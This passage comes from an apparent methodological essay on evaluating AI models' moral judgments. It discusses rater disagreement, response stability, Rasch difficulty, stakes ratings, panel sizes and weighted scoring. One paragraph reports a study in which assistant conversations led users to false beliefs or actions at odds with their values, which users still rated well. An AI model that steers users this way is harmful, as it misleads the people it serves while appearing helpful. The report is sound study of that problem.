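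Lay people's ratings of risk differ a good deal from person to person, but the averages are fairly stable. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated a 1978 study with the same 30 activities. Agreement among the 33 people who rated risk, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.37, compared with 0.50 in 1978. W is 1 when everyone gives the same ranking and 0 when there is no agreement. With 33 people, a W of 0.37 means that any two people's rankings have an average correlation of only about 0.35. But the ranking based on the whole group's averages had a correlation of 0.83 with the 1978 ranking, even though the 1978 participants were a much less varied group.

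A high risk rating also did not mean that people wanted change, so stakes ratings cannot substitute for verdicts. Participants gave handguns the highest average risk rating but, on average, considered the current level of risk from handguns roughly acceptable.

### Consequences that raters do not see

Averaging over many raters does not help when most of them miss the same consequence. Radon, for example, is an invisible, odorless radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground and can cause lung cancer years later. According to Bostrom's *Risk Perceptions*, experts in a 1987 study by the US Environmental Protection Agency ranked indoor radon near the top of 31 environmental problems. In polls from around the same time, the public ranked indoor air pollution such as radon much lower and put chemical waste disposal and water pollution at the top.

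Raters who don't see a serious consequence give a low stakes rating. If none of them see it, the ratings are low and unanimous, just as they are for a minor wrong such as a stolen lunch. This problem is specific to stakes ratings. Raters who don't know enough to reach a verdict may guess, but when their guesses differ, the disagreement is visible in the results.

In the example of the two models, suppose raters mistakenly rate the ten hard high-stakes cases as trivial. An evaluator who uses stakes as a proxy will find only easy cases in the "hard" group, where A scores 100%. An evaluator who uses stakes as a weight will calculate a weighted error total of 55 for A and 51 for B, so most of B's lead disappears because A's worst errors add very little to its total.

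The people who use AI advice may not notice the harm either. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations with the AI assistant Claude that could lead users to false beliefs, moral judgments that were not really their own, or actions at odds with their values. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than conversations in general, even when there were signs that a user had adopted a false belief. Approval fell below average when users had acted against their values, and in those conversations they often expressed regret. This is only indirect evidence, because a thumbs-up measures satisfaction rather than stakes, but it suggests that people mark an answer down for harm mainly when they can see it.

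Wording can hide stakes as well. In McKenzie and colleagues' artificial training examples, a program that only counted words could tell high stakes from low 88.9% of the time, using words such as "crisis" and "emergency". Raters may rely on similar cues and underrate a serious case described in dull language. Sometimes the text contains no cue, as in McKenzie and colleagues' example of a system that supplies live prices to a financial trading company, where even a routine request for a share price can have high stakes.

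An evaluator can reduce the problem by asking raters who else might be affected and how long it would take anyone to notice a mistake, and by letting them answer "don't know" instead of choosing a low number. The evaluator can also look at the highest ratings as well as the average. If nine raters give a case 2 and one gives it 9, the average is 2.7, but the one may have seen a consequence that the others missed. The evaluator can show that rater's reason to the others and ask them to rate the case again. Their ratings should rise if the reason is sound and stay low if the rater was merely alarmed. This works only if at least one rater has noticed the consequence.

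## Whether the measures agree and give the same result twice

An evaluator can test the sorting in two ways before scoring a model on the sorted cases. If disagreement, time, expert–lay gaps and stakes ratings all measure how hard a case is to check, they should rank the cases in roughly the same order. And if a proxy measures a lasting property of a case, it should put the case in the same stratum when the evaluator repeats the measurement with new raters, or with the same raters a week later.

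A proxy that gives inconsistent results when repeated cannot agree closely with other proxies. A proxy's reliability is the correlation between its results when it measures the same things twice. The expected correlation between two proxies is the correlation they would have without noise, times the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Two proxies with a reliability of 0.6 each will therefore correlate at only about 0.6, even if they track exactly the same property. A low correlation may mean that the proxies measure different things, or just that they are noisy.

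### Difficulty measures for exam questions

Hase and colleagues measured how closely their seven proxies for the difficulty of exam questions agreed, using Spearman's rank correlation. This is 1 when two measures put the questions in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one order reverses the other. The correlations were fairly low. Noise cannot be the whole explanation, because one of the proxies, the number of words in a question, is the same every time it is counted.

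Yet Llama-2-70b, an open model from Meta, got fewer questions right as difficulty rose by each proxy, except for answer length on one set of science questions. Evidently, questions can be hard in several ways that often don't occur together. If two proxies are unrelated and an evaluator takes the top 30% by each as the hard stratum, the two strata will share only about 30% of their questions.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, let language models define difficulty instead. They used the Rasch model, which Georg Rasch published in Denmark in 1960 for analysing tests:

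P(r_ij = 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_j − β_i)))

Here r_ij is 1 if examinee j answers question i correctly and 0 otherwise, θ_j is the examinee's ability and β_i is the question's difficulty. An examinee has a 50% chance of success when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit higher and 27% when it is one unit lower. When every examinee answers every question, the model ranks questions by how many examinees got them wrong. The model is more useful when examinees answer different questions, because it accounts for the possibility that one question went to a weaker group.

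Each of the six question sets had between 4,354 and 5,870 language models as examinees, with results taken from a public leaderboard. Kordi and colleagues then compared the Rasch difficulties with the older proxies. The table gives some of the correlations.

| Proxy | Questions | Correlation with difficulty for models |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | MATH (competition problems) | 0.56 |
| Number of reasoning steps | GSM8K (school word problems) | 0.49 |
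| Number of reasoning steps | MATH | −0.08 |
| Answer length | MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | −0.13 |
| Answer length | MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | −0.28 |

Answer length was the best guide to difficulty on one set of questions, but on another it correlated with difficulty in the opposite direction to what was expected. Thousands of examinees answered each question, so chance errors in the Rasch difficulties must be small, and the low agreement between the measures reflects real differences. The Rasch ranking held for newer models that had played no part in producing it. When the researchers divided the questions into ten bins by difficulty, these models' accuracy fell steadily from the easiest bin to the hardest.

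The choice of measure may also affect whether training on easy questions helps models answer hard ones. Hase and colleagues found that it does, though less as the gap in difficulty widens. On college science questions, eighth-grade examples gave 74% of the benefit of college-level ones, and third-grade examples gave 57%. Kordi and colleagues trained models on one difficulty bin at a time and found the gains mostly in neighbouring bins. On distant bins, some models did worse than they had without training. They partly blame the older difficulty measures for the conflicting results, but they also used smaller models and a different training method than Hase and colleagues.

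### Hard for models and hard for people

Kordi and colleagues conclude that models and people find different questions hard, but their comparison supports this only indirectly because it uses answer length and reasoning steps rather than observations of people trying to answer. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses better data, from four exams that real students had taken, including a US medical licensing exam with more than 300 students per question. It estimates Rasch difficulties from the answers of 21 models and compares them with the questions' difficulty for students. The correlations were 0.13 for the medical exam, 0.31 for English reading, and 0.30 and 0.39 for the verbal and mathematics parts of the SAT, a US college admission test. *RIDE* (2025) reports a similar correlation, 0.34, for competition mathematics.

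Many of the medical exam's questions were too easy for the models' answers to rank them by difficulty. At least nine in ten models correctly answered each of 76% of the questions, and the share was still 70% among the third that students found hardest. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably leave even fewer questions to rank. Asking the models to estimate how hard students would find each question worked no better. Their estimates had an average correlation of 0.28 with the students' results across models and exams. The models agreed with one another more than with the students' results, so pooling their estimates would not remove the error they share.

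Models can also disagree about how many items belong in the hardest group. Ehara (2026), in *Predicting Disagreement with Human Raters in LLM-as-a-Judge Difficulty Assessment*, had two open-weight models sort 10,004 English sentences into the six levels of a European scale of language proficiency. One model put 30 sentences in the top two levels and the other put 436 there. Even if all 30 were among the 436, the models would agree on less than 7% of the sentences that either one put there.

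People can rate difficulty more consistently when they have a detailed written scale. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), five of the paper's authors rated 900 test items on how much of various abilities each required, with three raters per item. Their agreement on four of these abilities was between 0.78 and 0.91, on an index where 1 is perfect and anything above 0.7 counts as good. Raters who don't know the scale might agree less. But the result suggests that some of the inconsistency in difficulty ratings comes from vague instructions, which an evaluator can fix.

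### The Rasch model without an answer key

It would be convenient to apply the Rasch model to value judgments, with people as the examinees, and its difficulty estimates can be very precise. *Representing Visual Evidence for Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) uses difficulties estimated from at least 200 student answers per question. The difficulties range from −2.91 to 1.96, with an average standard error of 0.061. With 20 people and a success rate near 50%, the standard error would be about 0.45, still small enough to separate very easy questions from very hard ones.

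But someone first has to mark each answer right or wrong, and value cases often have no answer key. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026), which fits the same kind of model to simulated students, compares each response with the answer key and records 1 or 0. Even in mathematics, this requirement excludes some questions. *Easy2Hard-Bench* (Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2024) estimated difficulty for competition problems but left out proofs and other problems without a unique short answer.

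An evaluator might use the majority verdict as the key. Suppose that all raters have an ability of 0 and a share p of them side with the majority. The Rasch difficulty is then

β = −ln(p / (1 − p))

β is −2.94 for a 95/5 split, −1.39 for 80/20 and 0 for an even split. It ranks cases in the same order as the consensus score and adds no information about them. Since the majority always has at least half the votes, β can never rise above 0, so no case can count as one that most raters get wrong. The rater with the most "ability" is now the one who most often sides with the majority. The model could still help when raters judge different cases, by allowing for raters who often dissent, but it could not show which dissenters were right.

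### Repeated kidney choices

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, needed no answer key because they compared people with themselves. Their study is especially useful here because they measured several proxies on the same moral choices. They recruited 1,410 people for up to five online sessions about two days apart, and kept the 404 who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

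In each session, participants made 60 choices about which of two hypothetical patients should have priority for the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years of life gained, years on the waiting list, number of dependents and past violent crimes. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the patients and features in a different order to make them harder to recognise. In two of these pairs, one feature favoured one patient and seven favoured the other. In two more, each patient had two features in their favour and the other four were equal. In the last two, each patient had four features in their favour.

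The researchers measured response stability for each person and pair:

stability = times the person chose their more frequent option / times they saw the pair

People departed from their usual choice about 6 to 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair, and were most stable on the two lopsided pairs. A rate of 20% is higher than it may seem. The usual choice is whichever one a person made more often, so someone who tossed a coin would depart from it only about 34% of the time over six showings and 38% over ten.

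The researchers inferred how hard each participant found each choice instead of asking. They used the person's choices on pairs that did not repeat to estimate how much weight the person gave each feature, then used those weights to give both patients in a pair a total score. They treated a pair as harder the closer the two totals were. They then fitted a regression that predicted stability from three quantities.

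| Predictor | Effect on stability per unit | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the pair for that person | −0.043 | 0.002 |
| How evenly the person spread weight across features | −0.117 | 0.014 |
| Average response time, scaled from 0 to 1 for each person | −0.081 | 0.032 |

All three effects were statistically significant, but the evidence is by far the weakest for response time. The effect of response time is also small. Stability falls by 0.08 between a person's fastest and slowest responses, and their average times for different pairs will usually be much closer together than that. The spread of weights can have a larger effect. The spread ranges from 0 for someone who looks at only one feature to 2.08 for someone who weighs all eight equally, and the regression predicts stability 0.24 lower for the second person.

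After the regression controlled for these three factors, the remaining variance between people was more than three times the variance between pairs. How stable a case seems therefore depends heavily on who judges it. A new panel with more people who weigh everything could make the same case look less stable.

Participants also agreed less with one another on the pairs where they were less stable. Disagreement, instability and inferred difficulty were correlated with one another and, more weakly, with response time. This is the best evidence here that such proxies agree on moral cases. However, the researchers chose the six pairs from 17 candidates partly because levels of agreement on them varied widely in a pilot study. Choosing such different cases makes a relationship look stronger than it would on an ordinary set. Response time and agreement are also not independent evidence if the drift-diffusion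 model is right.

None of these quantities measures how easily a judgment can be checked, since a person may be torn between two patients after considering everything relevant, or may choose the same patient ten times because of the same misunderstanding. The participants were lay people making hypothetical choices, and transplant doctors might differ from them in how stable their choices are and how quickly they make them.

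The earlier kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues shows how finely these proxies can sort judgments. The table lists the study's six repeated pairs from most to least agreement.

| Agreement | Stability | Median response time |
|---|---|---|
| 99.7% | 99.6% | 5 seconds |
| 99.5% | 99.4% | 6 seconds |
| 99.2% | 99.0% | 5 seconds |
| 71.9% | 87.9% | 6 seconds |
| 63.2% | 85.8% | 7 seconds |
| 52.9% | 86.4% | 7 seconds |

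Agreement and stability both separate the three settled pairs from the three contested ones. Median time nearly separates them too, but one settled pair and one contested pair tie at 6 seconds. Within the contested group, agreement falls from 72% to 53% while stability hardly changes. An evaluator could therefore use either agreement or stability to sort the pairs into two strata and get the same result, but the two measures would give different results with five strata.

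Researchers need to measure how much people disagree, because their guesses can be wrong. In a smaller first study, Boerstler and colleagues designed three pairs to be controversial, but more than 75% of participants agreed on two of them.

### Why a second verdict may differ

Raters sometimes change a verdict because they have thought more about the case, though the usual assumption is that one of the two answers was a slip. In interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, two participants changed their minds about whether a patient's dependents should count when the interviewer asked for their reasons. Four said that they needed more information and that it could change their initial judgment. Instability of this kind suggests that the case is worth checking further, while a random slip is only a reason to ask again.

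Many of Keswani and colleagues' participants, including the most stable, relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what they cared about, or they may have grown tired. We can't tell which from their choices alone.

Cases near the extremes also tend to move towards the middle when someone measures them again. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two people rated some texts for subjectivity a second time. Ratings changed more for texts with larger original disagreements, and the two people agreed far better the second time, with a correlation of 0.68. A clearer understanding of the task may explain some of this. But if researchers select texts because two ratings were far apart, some of those gaps will be due to a fluke rating, and they will shrink even if nobody has learned anything. A stratum of "most contested" cases will likewise look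 less contested when a new panel judges it.

Few researchers check whether the same person gives the same answer twice. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count of more than 80,000 papers on language processing, of which only 56 reported the result of such a check. Most researchers rely on agreement between people instead.

### How many raters a case needs

With only a few raters, chance can put a case in the wrong stratum. Suppose 80% of a population finds some conduct acceptable. Three raters drawn at random will be unanimous with probability 0.8³ + 0.2³ = 0.52, so this contested case will look settled slightly more than half the time. The table gives the chance of unanimity for other splits and panel sizes.

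| True split | 3 raters | 5 raters | 10 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95/5 | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 80/20 | 52% | 33% | 11% |
| 60/40 | 28% | 9% | 0.6% |

Five raters are better than three, but a third of 80/20 cases still look unanimous. Ten raters create a different problem, because 40% of 95/5 cases then have at least one dissenter. "Unanimous" is therefore a different standard for each panel size, so evaluators should not compare strata based on unanimity across datasets with different numbers of raters.

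Narrow bins require many more raters. Russo and colleagues' Reddit dilemmas average 32 judgments each and are sorted into five bins, each 0.1 wide. If a dilemma's true consensus score is 0.75, in the middle of its bin, its measured score will fall in that bin only about 46% of the time with 32 raters, and about three-quarters of the time with 100.

For ratings on a scale, a standard formula due to Spearman and Brown gives the reliability of the average of k raters from the reliability r of a single rater:

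reliability of the average = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), one annotator's grade on a scale from 0 to 4 had a reliability of 0.57. The panel average had a reliability of 0.80, which is what the Spearman-Brown formula gives for three annotators. Judgments that involve values can be much less reliable. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports a single-rater reliability of 0.27 for three experts who rated AI answers about mental health. By the same formula, reaching 0.80 would take 11 such experts. It would take about 42 for ratings of boundaries and ethical disclaimers, where reliability was 0.09.

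Adding more experts might not make the result repeatable, because these three disagreed systematically, in line with different clinical frameworks. A large panel's average would then be repeatable only if the next panel had the same mix of frameworks. The experts also disagreed most on the items with the highest stakes, so sorting these answers by stakes or by disagreement would have given somewhat similar results. The two measures could differ elsewhere, since experts might all agree about an obvious emergency.

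The number of raters needed depends on what the ratings are for. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) finds that about 20 annotators per item are enough to estimate how polarised opinions are, and that adding more improves the estimate little. Comparing two models can take more. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) puts the best number at 40 per item for one dataset and 9 for another if the analysis ignores how each rater behaves across items, and at 100 and 20 if it takes that behaviour into account. The numbers rise because a rater who is strict on one item is often strict on the next, so errors cancel out more slowly than they would with new raters for every item.

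Using more raters per case usually means using fewer cases. An evaluator who can collect 3,200 judgments can get 100 on each of 32 cases or five on each of 640. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that collecting as many as 100 responses per item can give more reproducible comparisons than collecting fewer responses on more items. But if 32 cases are split into several strata, each stratum has only a handful, which may be too few to represent the moral questions people ask.

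### What misfiled cases do to the scores

Misfiled cases make strata look more alike than they are. Suppose half the cases in a test have a true split of 95/5 and half have 80/20, and an evaluator calls a case easy if five raters all agree and hard otherwise. Based on the table above, 30% of the "easy" stratum would be 80/20 cases, and 25% of the "hard" stratum would be 95/5 cases.

Now suppose that a model is right on 95% of truly easy cases and 60% of truly hard ones, and that a quarter of each stratum belongs in the other:

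- measured accuracy on easy cases = 0.75 × 95 + 0.25 × 60 = 86.25%
- measured accuracy on hard cases = 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 95 = 68.75%

The measured gap between the easy and hard strata is the true gap multiplied by 1 − m_E − m_H, where m_E and m_H are the shares of each stratum that are misfiled. If these shares add up to 0.5, a true gap of 35 points is measured as 17.5. If half of each stratum is misfiled, the measured gap is zero.

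A smaller gap is also harder to detect. With 25 cases in each stratum, the standard error of the gap is about 11 or 12 points, so a gap of 35 points would be clear, but one of 17.5 could easily be due to chance. Detecting the smaller gap with confidence takes about 100 cases per stratum, which reduces the standard error to about 6 points.

An evaluator who knew what share of each stratum was misfiled could recover the true gap by dividing the measured gap by 1 − m_E − m_H. With a quarter of each stratum misfiled, this doubles both the gap and its standard error. The correction also assumes that the model does as well on misfiled hard cases as on other hard cases. If the same misleading detail made the raters agree and the model go wrong, the model will do worse on the misfiled cases, and the correction will be too small.

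### Matching the sorting to the claim

Disagreement among raters is the measure most likely to be reliable enough for sorting, provided each case has about 20 raters and there are only two or three strata. In the two studies that Cummins and Cummins compared, approval rates replicated closely but decision times did not, so decision times can help explain why raters disagree but should not determine a case's stratum. The average risk ratings in Fox-Glassman and Weber's repeat study were stable enough to set a few broad weights. Measured gaps between experts and lay people are no more reliable than the smaller panel's ratings, and the smaller panel is nearly always the experts.

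A sorting that is accurate enough to compare groups may be too inaccurate to label individual cases. If a quarter of each stratum is misfiled, an evaluator can show that a model does worse on contested cases in general, but cannot say with confidence that any particular case is contested. A stable ranking of models does not solve this problem. *Whose Gold?* (2026) warns against inferring from a stable leaderboard that verdicts on single items are reliable, because models that are far apart keep their order even when many verdicts change.

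Random sorting errors can hide a drop in accuracy on hard cases, but they do not tend to create one. A rough sorting is therefore enough to support the claim that a model does worse on hard cases, but not the claim that it does equally well on easy and hard cases, because the errors may have made a large gap look small.

A drop in a model's score on contested cases can come from sampling error in the reference verdicts. If five raters supply both the consensus score and the reference verdict, their majority will differ from the population's about 32% of the time on a 60/40 case, but only about 0.1% of the time on a 95/5 case. A model that always gave the population's majority verdict would then score about 68% on the 60/40 cases and almost 100% on the 95/5 cases. The evaluator therefore needs a large panel for the reference verdicts on contested cases, even if a smaller one is enough to sort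 them.

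## Building the strata and scoring a model on them

Once an evaluator has a reliable proxy and enough raters, building the test takes six steps.

1. Draw cases from the intended use. For a model that will advise people on family and medical decisions, this means sampling real requests of those kinds at the rate users send them.
2. Have one group of raters supply the proxy measurements.
3. Fix the cut-offs between strata before scoring any model.
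4. Get the reference verdicts from a second group of raters.
5. Score the model in each stratum and report the number of cases alongside the score.
6. Give a random sample from each stratum to new raters and count how many cases would move.

Evaluators often skip the first step and use whatever questions are available. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, used the answers of at least 12 models to estimate the difficulty of the questions in 25 popular benchmarks. On ten of the benchmarks, the questions would have to move by an average of at least a tenth of the difficulty range to be spread evenly over it. An even spread isn't right for every purpose, but the average score on such a benchmark gives some difficulty levels more weight than others, and nobody chose those weights. Eight benchmarks also had no questions in a stretch covering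 at least a tenth of the range. Sun and colleagues prove that a test can completely miss an improvement within such a stretch, however many times the evaluator runs it.

The third step stops an evaluator from moving a cut-off until an unwelcome result disappears. Companies that run online experiments face the same temptation. *Variance Reduction for Heavy-Tailed Monetization Metrics in Ranking Experiments via Post-Stratification* (2026) describes a team whose rules require it to freeze the thresholds before the analysis, reject results from any stratum with fewer than 50 users, and show the raw and reweighted figures together.

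The fourth step needs a second group of raters because using the same raters to sort and label cases can lower a model's score on "hard" cases even when they are no harder than the rest. Suppose the population splits 60/40 on every case in a test, so all are equally contested. Five raters judge each case. The evaluator calls a case easy if they are unanimous and hard otherwise, then uses their majority as the reference verdict. A model that always gives the population's majority verdict will score 88% on the "easy" cases and 66% on the "hard" ones, because a panel that happens to be unanimous is less likely to have chosen the minority view. If a separate panel of five provides the reference verdicts, the model scores 68% in both strata.

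In the last step, two noisy sortings will disagree more often than either one is wrong. If each independently puts 10% of cases in the wrong one of two strata, they will disagree on 18%. A larger panel for the second measurement brings the disagreement rate closer to the true rate of misfiling, which the evaluator needs to judge how much misfiling has shrunk the gap between strata.

### One scale or a grid

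An evaluator with several proxies for difficulty can combine them into one scale or keep them separate in a grid, with disagreement on one axis and, for example, the expert–lay gap on the other.

A combined scale lets a low value on one proxy cancel a high value on another. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* gives an example in which a system has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system should fail because its second ability is too low, but its average ability is 2.25 and the average demand is 1.25, so anyone comparing the averages would expect it to succeed. Similarly, a long contract that nobody disputes and a family quarrel that people judge in seconds but disagree about may both fall in the middle of a combined scale of value judgments. If a model handles contracts well and quarrels badly, its score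 on the middle stratum will be mediocre, and readers won't be able to tell why from the score.

A grid shows why each case is hard to check, but it can leave few cases in each cell. Four proxies with two levels each make 16 cells, so 900 cases would average 56 per cell, and some cells would be nearly empty. Two proxies make four cells, which is manageable. A proxy is also only worth using as an axis if it varies among the cases. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) raises this problem for language ability. All 19,535 of its test items required language ability, but 97% required it only at the two lowest levels.

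The combined scale is justified if the proxies rank the cases in nearly the same order, which they seldom do, or if the evaluator has learned from data how much weight to give each proxy. To learn the weights, the evaluator can take cases with trustworthy reference verdicts, measure how often raters reach the verdict, and fit a regression that predicts this rate from the proxies. The evaluator can then apply the fitted weights to the other cases. The scale then estimates checkability itself, although it may fail on cases unlike those used to fit it, including those with no reference verdict.

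A grid is better when the evaluator plans to act on the result, because reviewers need more time for slow cases, while cases with a wide expert–lay gap need different reviewers. In *What Makes Something Hard(er)?*, Cui, Debelak and colleagues (2026) similarly criticize the Rasch model for giving each question a single difficulty without explaining what makes it hard. Stakes should be left out of both designs and used later to weight errors.

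### Scoring against one rater at a time

Models are usually scored by how often they match the raters' majority label on each item. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) argue in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* that this is often a mistake. They recommend scoring the model against each rater separately and averaging the scores, unless every item has an objectively correct label and an error does the same harm on an obvious item as on a borderline one.

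Merging raters' labels into a single majority label exaggerates the majority. Suppose 60% of people find some conduct acceptable and a model calls it acceptable. Scoring the model against individual raters gives 0.6 on average. Against the majority of five raters, the expected score is 0.68, and it approaches 1 as the panel grows. Merged labels can even put two models in the wrong order, because matching a narrow majority earns full credit.

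If both answers are yes, only the correct label matters. Resnick and colleagues show that no fixed panel size then guarantees the right score, and that a larger panel can misrank two models that a single rater would rank correctly. An evaluator who takes considered judgment as the standard and counts all errors equally is in this position, and has to obtain the considered judgments rather than rely on a quick poll.

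A model's score against individual raters is hard to interpret on its own, because even a perfect model can't match every rater when raters disagree. So Resnick and colleagues compare the model with panels of people. They split each item's raters into a benchmark panel, which takes the model's place, and an evaluation rater, whose rating is used to score both the panel and the model. A "power curve" plots the benchmark panel's score against its size. The model's *rater equivalence* is the size of the smallest panel that scores at least as well as the model.

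Resnick and colleagues found a rater equivalence of 7.63 for a program that detects personal attacks in Wikipedia comments, after adjusting its probabilities to match observed frequencies. A program that rated the credibility of news events scored only 0.48, less than one person's opinion. In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot answers, GPT-5 was equivalent to about two raters. The figure depends on how the evaluator combines the panel's verdicts. Reddit votes on pairs of images were equivalent to 2.39 raters under Resnick and colleagues' preferred method and 11.41 under a cruder one, because a panel is easier to match when its verdicts are combined badly.

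The evaluator draws a separate power curve for each stratum. For two strata, the table gives the expected agreement with one randomly chosen rater, assuming every case in a stratum has the same split.

| Source of the verdict | 95/5 cases | 60/40 cases |
|---|---|---|
| One rater | 90.5% | 52.0% |
| Majority of three raters | 94.3% | 53.0% |
| Majority of five raters | 94.9% | 53.7% |
| Population's majority verdict | 95.0% | 60.0% |

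A model might score 91% on the first stratum and 54% on the second, yet be barely better than one rater on the easy cases and better than a panel of five on the hard ones. The raw score and the comparison with raters should be reported together. A score of 54% on the hard cases means that the model sides with the population's majority on only 70% of them. That still beats a panel of five because so small a panel is a poor guide to the majority view when the public is closely divided.

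The power curve is also nearly flat in the hard stratum, so a small error in the score produces a large error in the rater equivalence. With 80 hard cases, and enough raters to know the split on each, the 95% interval around a score of 54% runs from 52% to 56%, which is consistent with a rater equivalence of anywhere from 1 to about 17.

Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) offer a yes-or-no version of the comparison in *AltRA-Test*. They repeatedly draw three human verdicts on each item, replace one with the model's, and measure how Krippendorff's alpha changes. The model passes if they can be confident that disagreement rises by no more than 10%. About 100 items are often enough, and models passed in 35% of 201 pairings of model and dataset. But the test assumes that people share a view for the model to preserve, so they recommend it only where alpha is at least 0.2. If the two verdicts are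 equally common overall, alpha falls below 0.2 once the typical split is closer than about 72/28, and it is 0.04 for 60/40 cases. The test is therefore unsuitable for the most contested stratum.

### Weights and margins

Suppose an evaluator has sorted 900 cases into three strata and scored a model against considered judgments.

| Stratum | Cases | Correct | Score | 95% margin | Share of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
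| Easy | 600 | 570 | 95% | ±1.7 points | 40% |
| Middle | 220 | 187 | 85% | ±4.7 points | 30% |
| Hard | 80 | 48 | 60% | ±10.7 points | 30% |

The plain average is 805 out of 900, or 89.4%. It is high because two-thirds of the cases are easy, whereas only 40% of the questions that users ask are. Weighting each stratum by its share of use gives

0.40 × 95 + 0.30 × 85 + 0.30 × 60 = 81.5%

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recommends taking such weights from usage logs. Moving ten percentage points of use from the easy stratum to the hard one lowers the result by 3.5 points, so the weights need care. Without logs, an evaluator might weight the strata equally, which gives 80%. Sun and colleagues defend an even weighting over the difficulty scale when nobody knows where two models differ. With equally weighted strata, however, the result also depends on the cut-offs, because splitting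 the easy stratum in two would raise the total weight of easy cases from a third to a half.

Weights can reverse a ranking. A second model that scored 92%, 85% and 75% would have a plain average of 88.8%, lower than the first model's, but a weighted average of 84.8%, higher than the first model's.

Cases can also drop out after sampling, for example because raters can't settle on a reference verdict. If this happens more often with hard cases, the remaining cases will be easier overall than the original sample. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) corrects a similar loss by weighting each difficulty group by its share of the original questions. This works only if the remaining hard cases resemble the missing ones.

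The margin for the hard stratum comes from the usual formula for a proportion:

1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 80) = 0.107

The model's true score on such cases could plausibly be from 49% to 71%. Guessing between two verdicts would score about 50%, so the model might be guessing. Even this range may be too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tests of 100 questions and found that intervals from this formula contained the true value 92.5% of the time instead of 95%. They recommend the Wilson interval, which also stays between 0 and 100% and doesn't shrink to zero width when a model gets everything right. Here the Wilson interval is 49% to 70%, which is only slightly different, but the choice of formula would matter more for a stratum of 20 cases.

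Halving the hard stratum's margin to 5.4 points takes four times as many hard cases, or 320. The original pool of 900 contained 80, so finding another 240 at that rate would mean sorting about 2,700 more cases.

If enough sorted cases are available, dividing the same 900 verdicts differently among the strata can narrow the margin of the weighted average. Proportional allocation gives each stratum a number of cases in proportion to its share of use. Neyman allocation makes the margin as small as possible by setting the number of cases in proportion to that share multiplied by the standard deviation of scores within the stratum. For right-or-wrong verdicts, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the proportion that are right.

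| Allocation | Easy | Middle | Hard | Margin, weighted average | Margin, hard stratum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As collected | 600 | 220 | 80 | ±3.6 | ±10.7 |
| Proportional | 360 | 270 | 270 | ±2.3 | ±5.8 |
| Neyman | 230 | 282 | 388 | ±2.2 | ±4.9 |

Nearly all the improvement in the weighted average comes from proportional allocation, which matches each stratum's share of the cases to its share in use. Neyman allocation adds little, and it requires knowing the spread of scores within each stratum before scoring the model. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that proportional allocation minimises a bound on the error that holds whatever the spread is, so it is safer for a new model.

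Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, estimated the spread of scores within each stratum from a smaller model's answers and needed 22.9% fewer labels on average than random sampling. Their questions all had answer keys. They also prove that the estimated average over the pool is unbiased however the evaluator draws the strata. But bad sorting can still hide a stratum where the model does poorly.

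### What a trend shows about a model

The model in the example falls from 95% to 60% as cases get harder. This could mean that its values are sound only on the surface, but the decline has several other possible causes. The harder cases may be hard for everyone, which the majority-verdict baseline and the power curve would show. The reference verdicts may also be worse for the harder cases. In a study of what makes school mathematics problems hard for language models, Cui and colleagues found that about 1% of the problems seemed to have faulty reference answers. Those problems were 3.7 units harder on the Rasch scale than the rest, so a model with a 50% chance of being marked correct on an ordinary problem would have about a 2% chance on one of them.

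The main rival explanation is that the model lacks knowledge or reasoning ability. A model that lacks information about whether an effective treatment exists may misjudge a placebo trial even if it gives patients' welfare the same weight as the raters do. *Position* (2026), a paper on how to evaluate moral reasoning in AI, distinguishes having human-like priorities, as this model does, from correctly applying moral principles to a particular case.

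There is evidence that a model's ability affects its moral judgments. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, gave 75 model configurations thousands of dilemmas in which a driverless car must hit someone. He measured how far each model's preferences, such as saving the young over the old, were from the human average. The distance fell by about 21% for every tenfold increase in model size. Models that reasoned at length were also closer to the human average, and the difference was larger among small models.

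*MoReBench*, by contrast, found that scores on general reasoning, mathematics and coding tests largely did not predict scores on its moral dilemmas. In three model families, the smallest model did best. Because *MoReBench*'s rubrics have faults, this is weak evidence that moral reasoning is a separate skill, but it is reason enough not to assume that general ability explains every decline.

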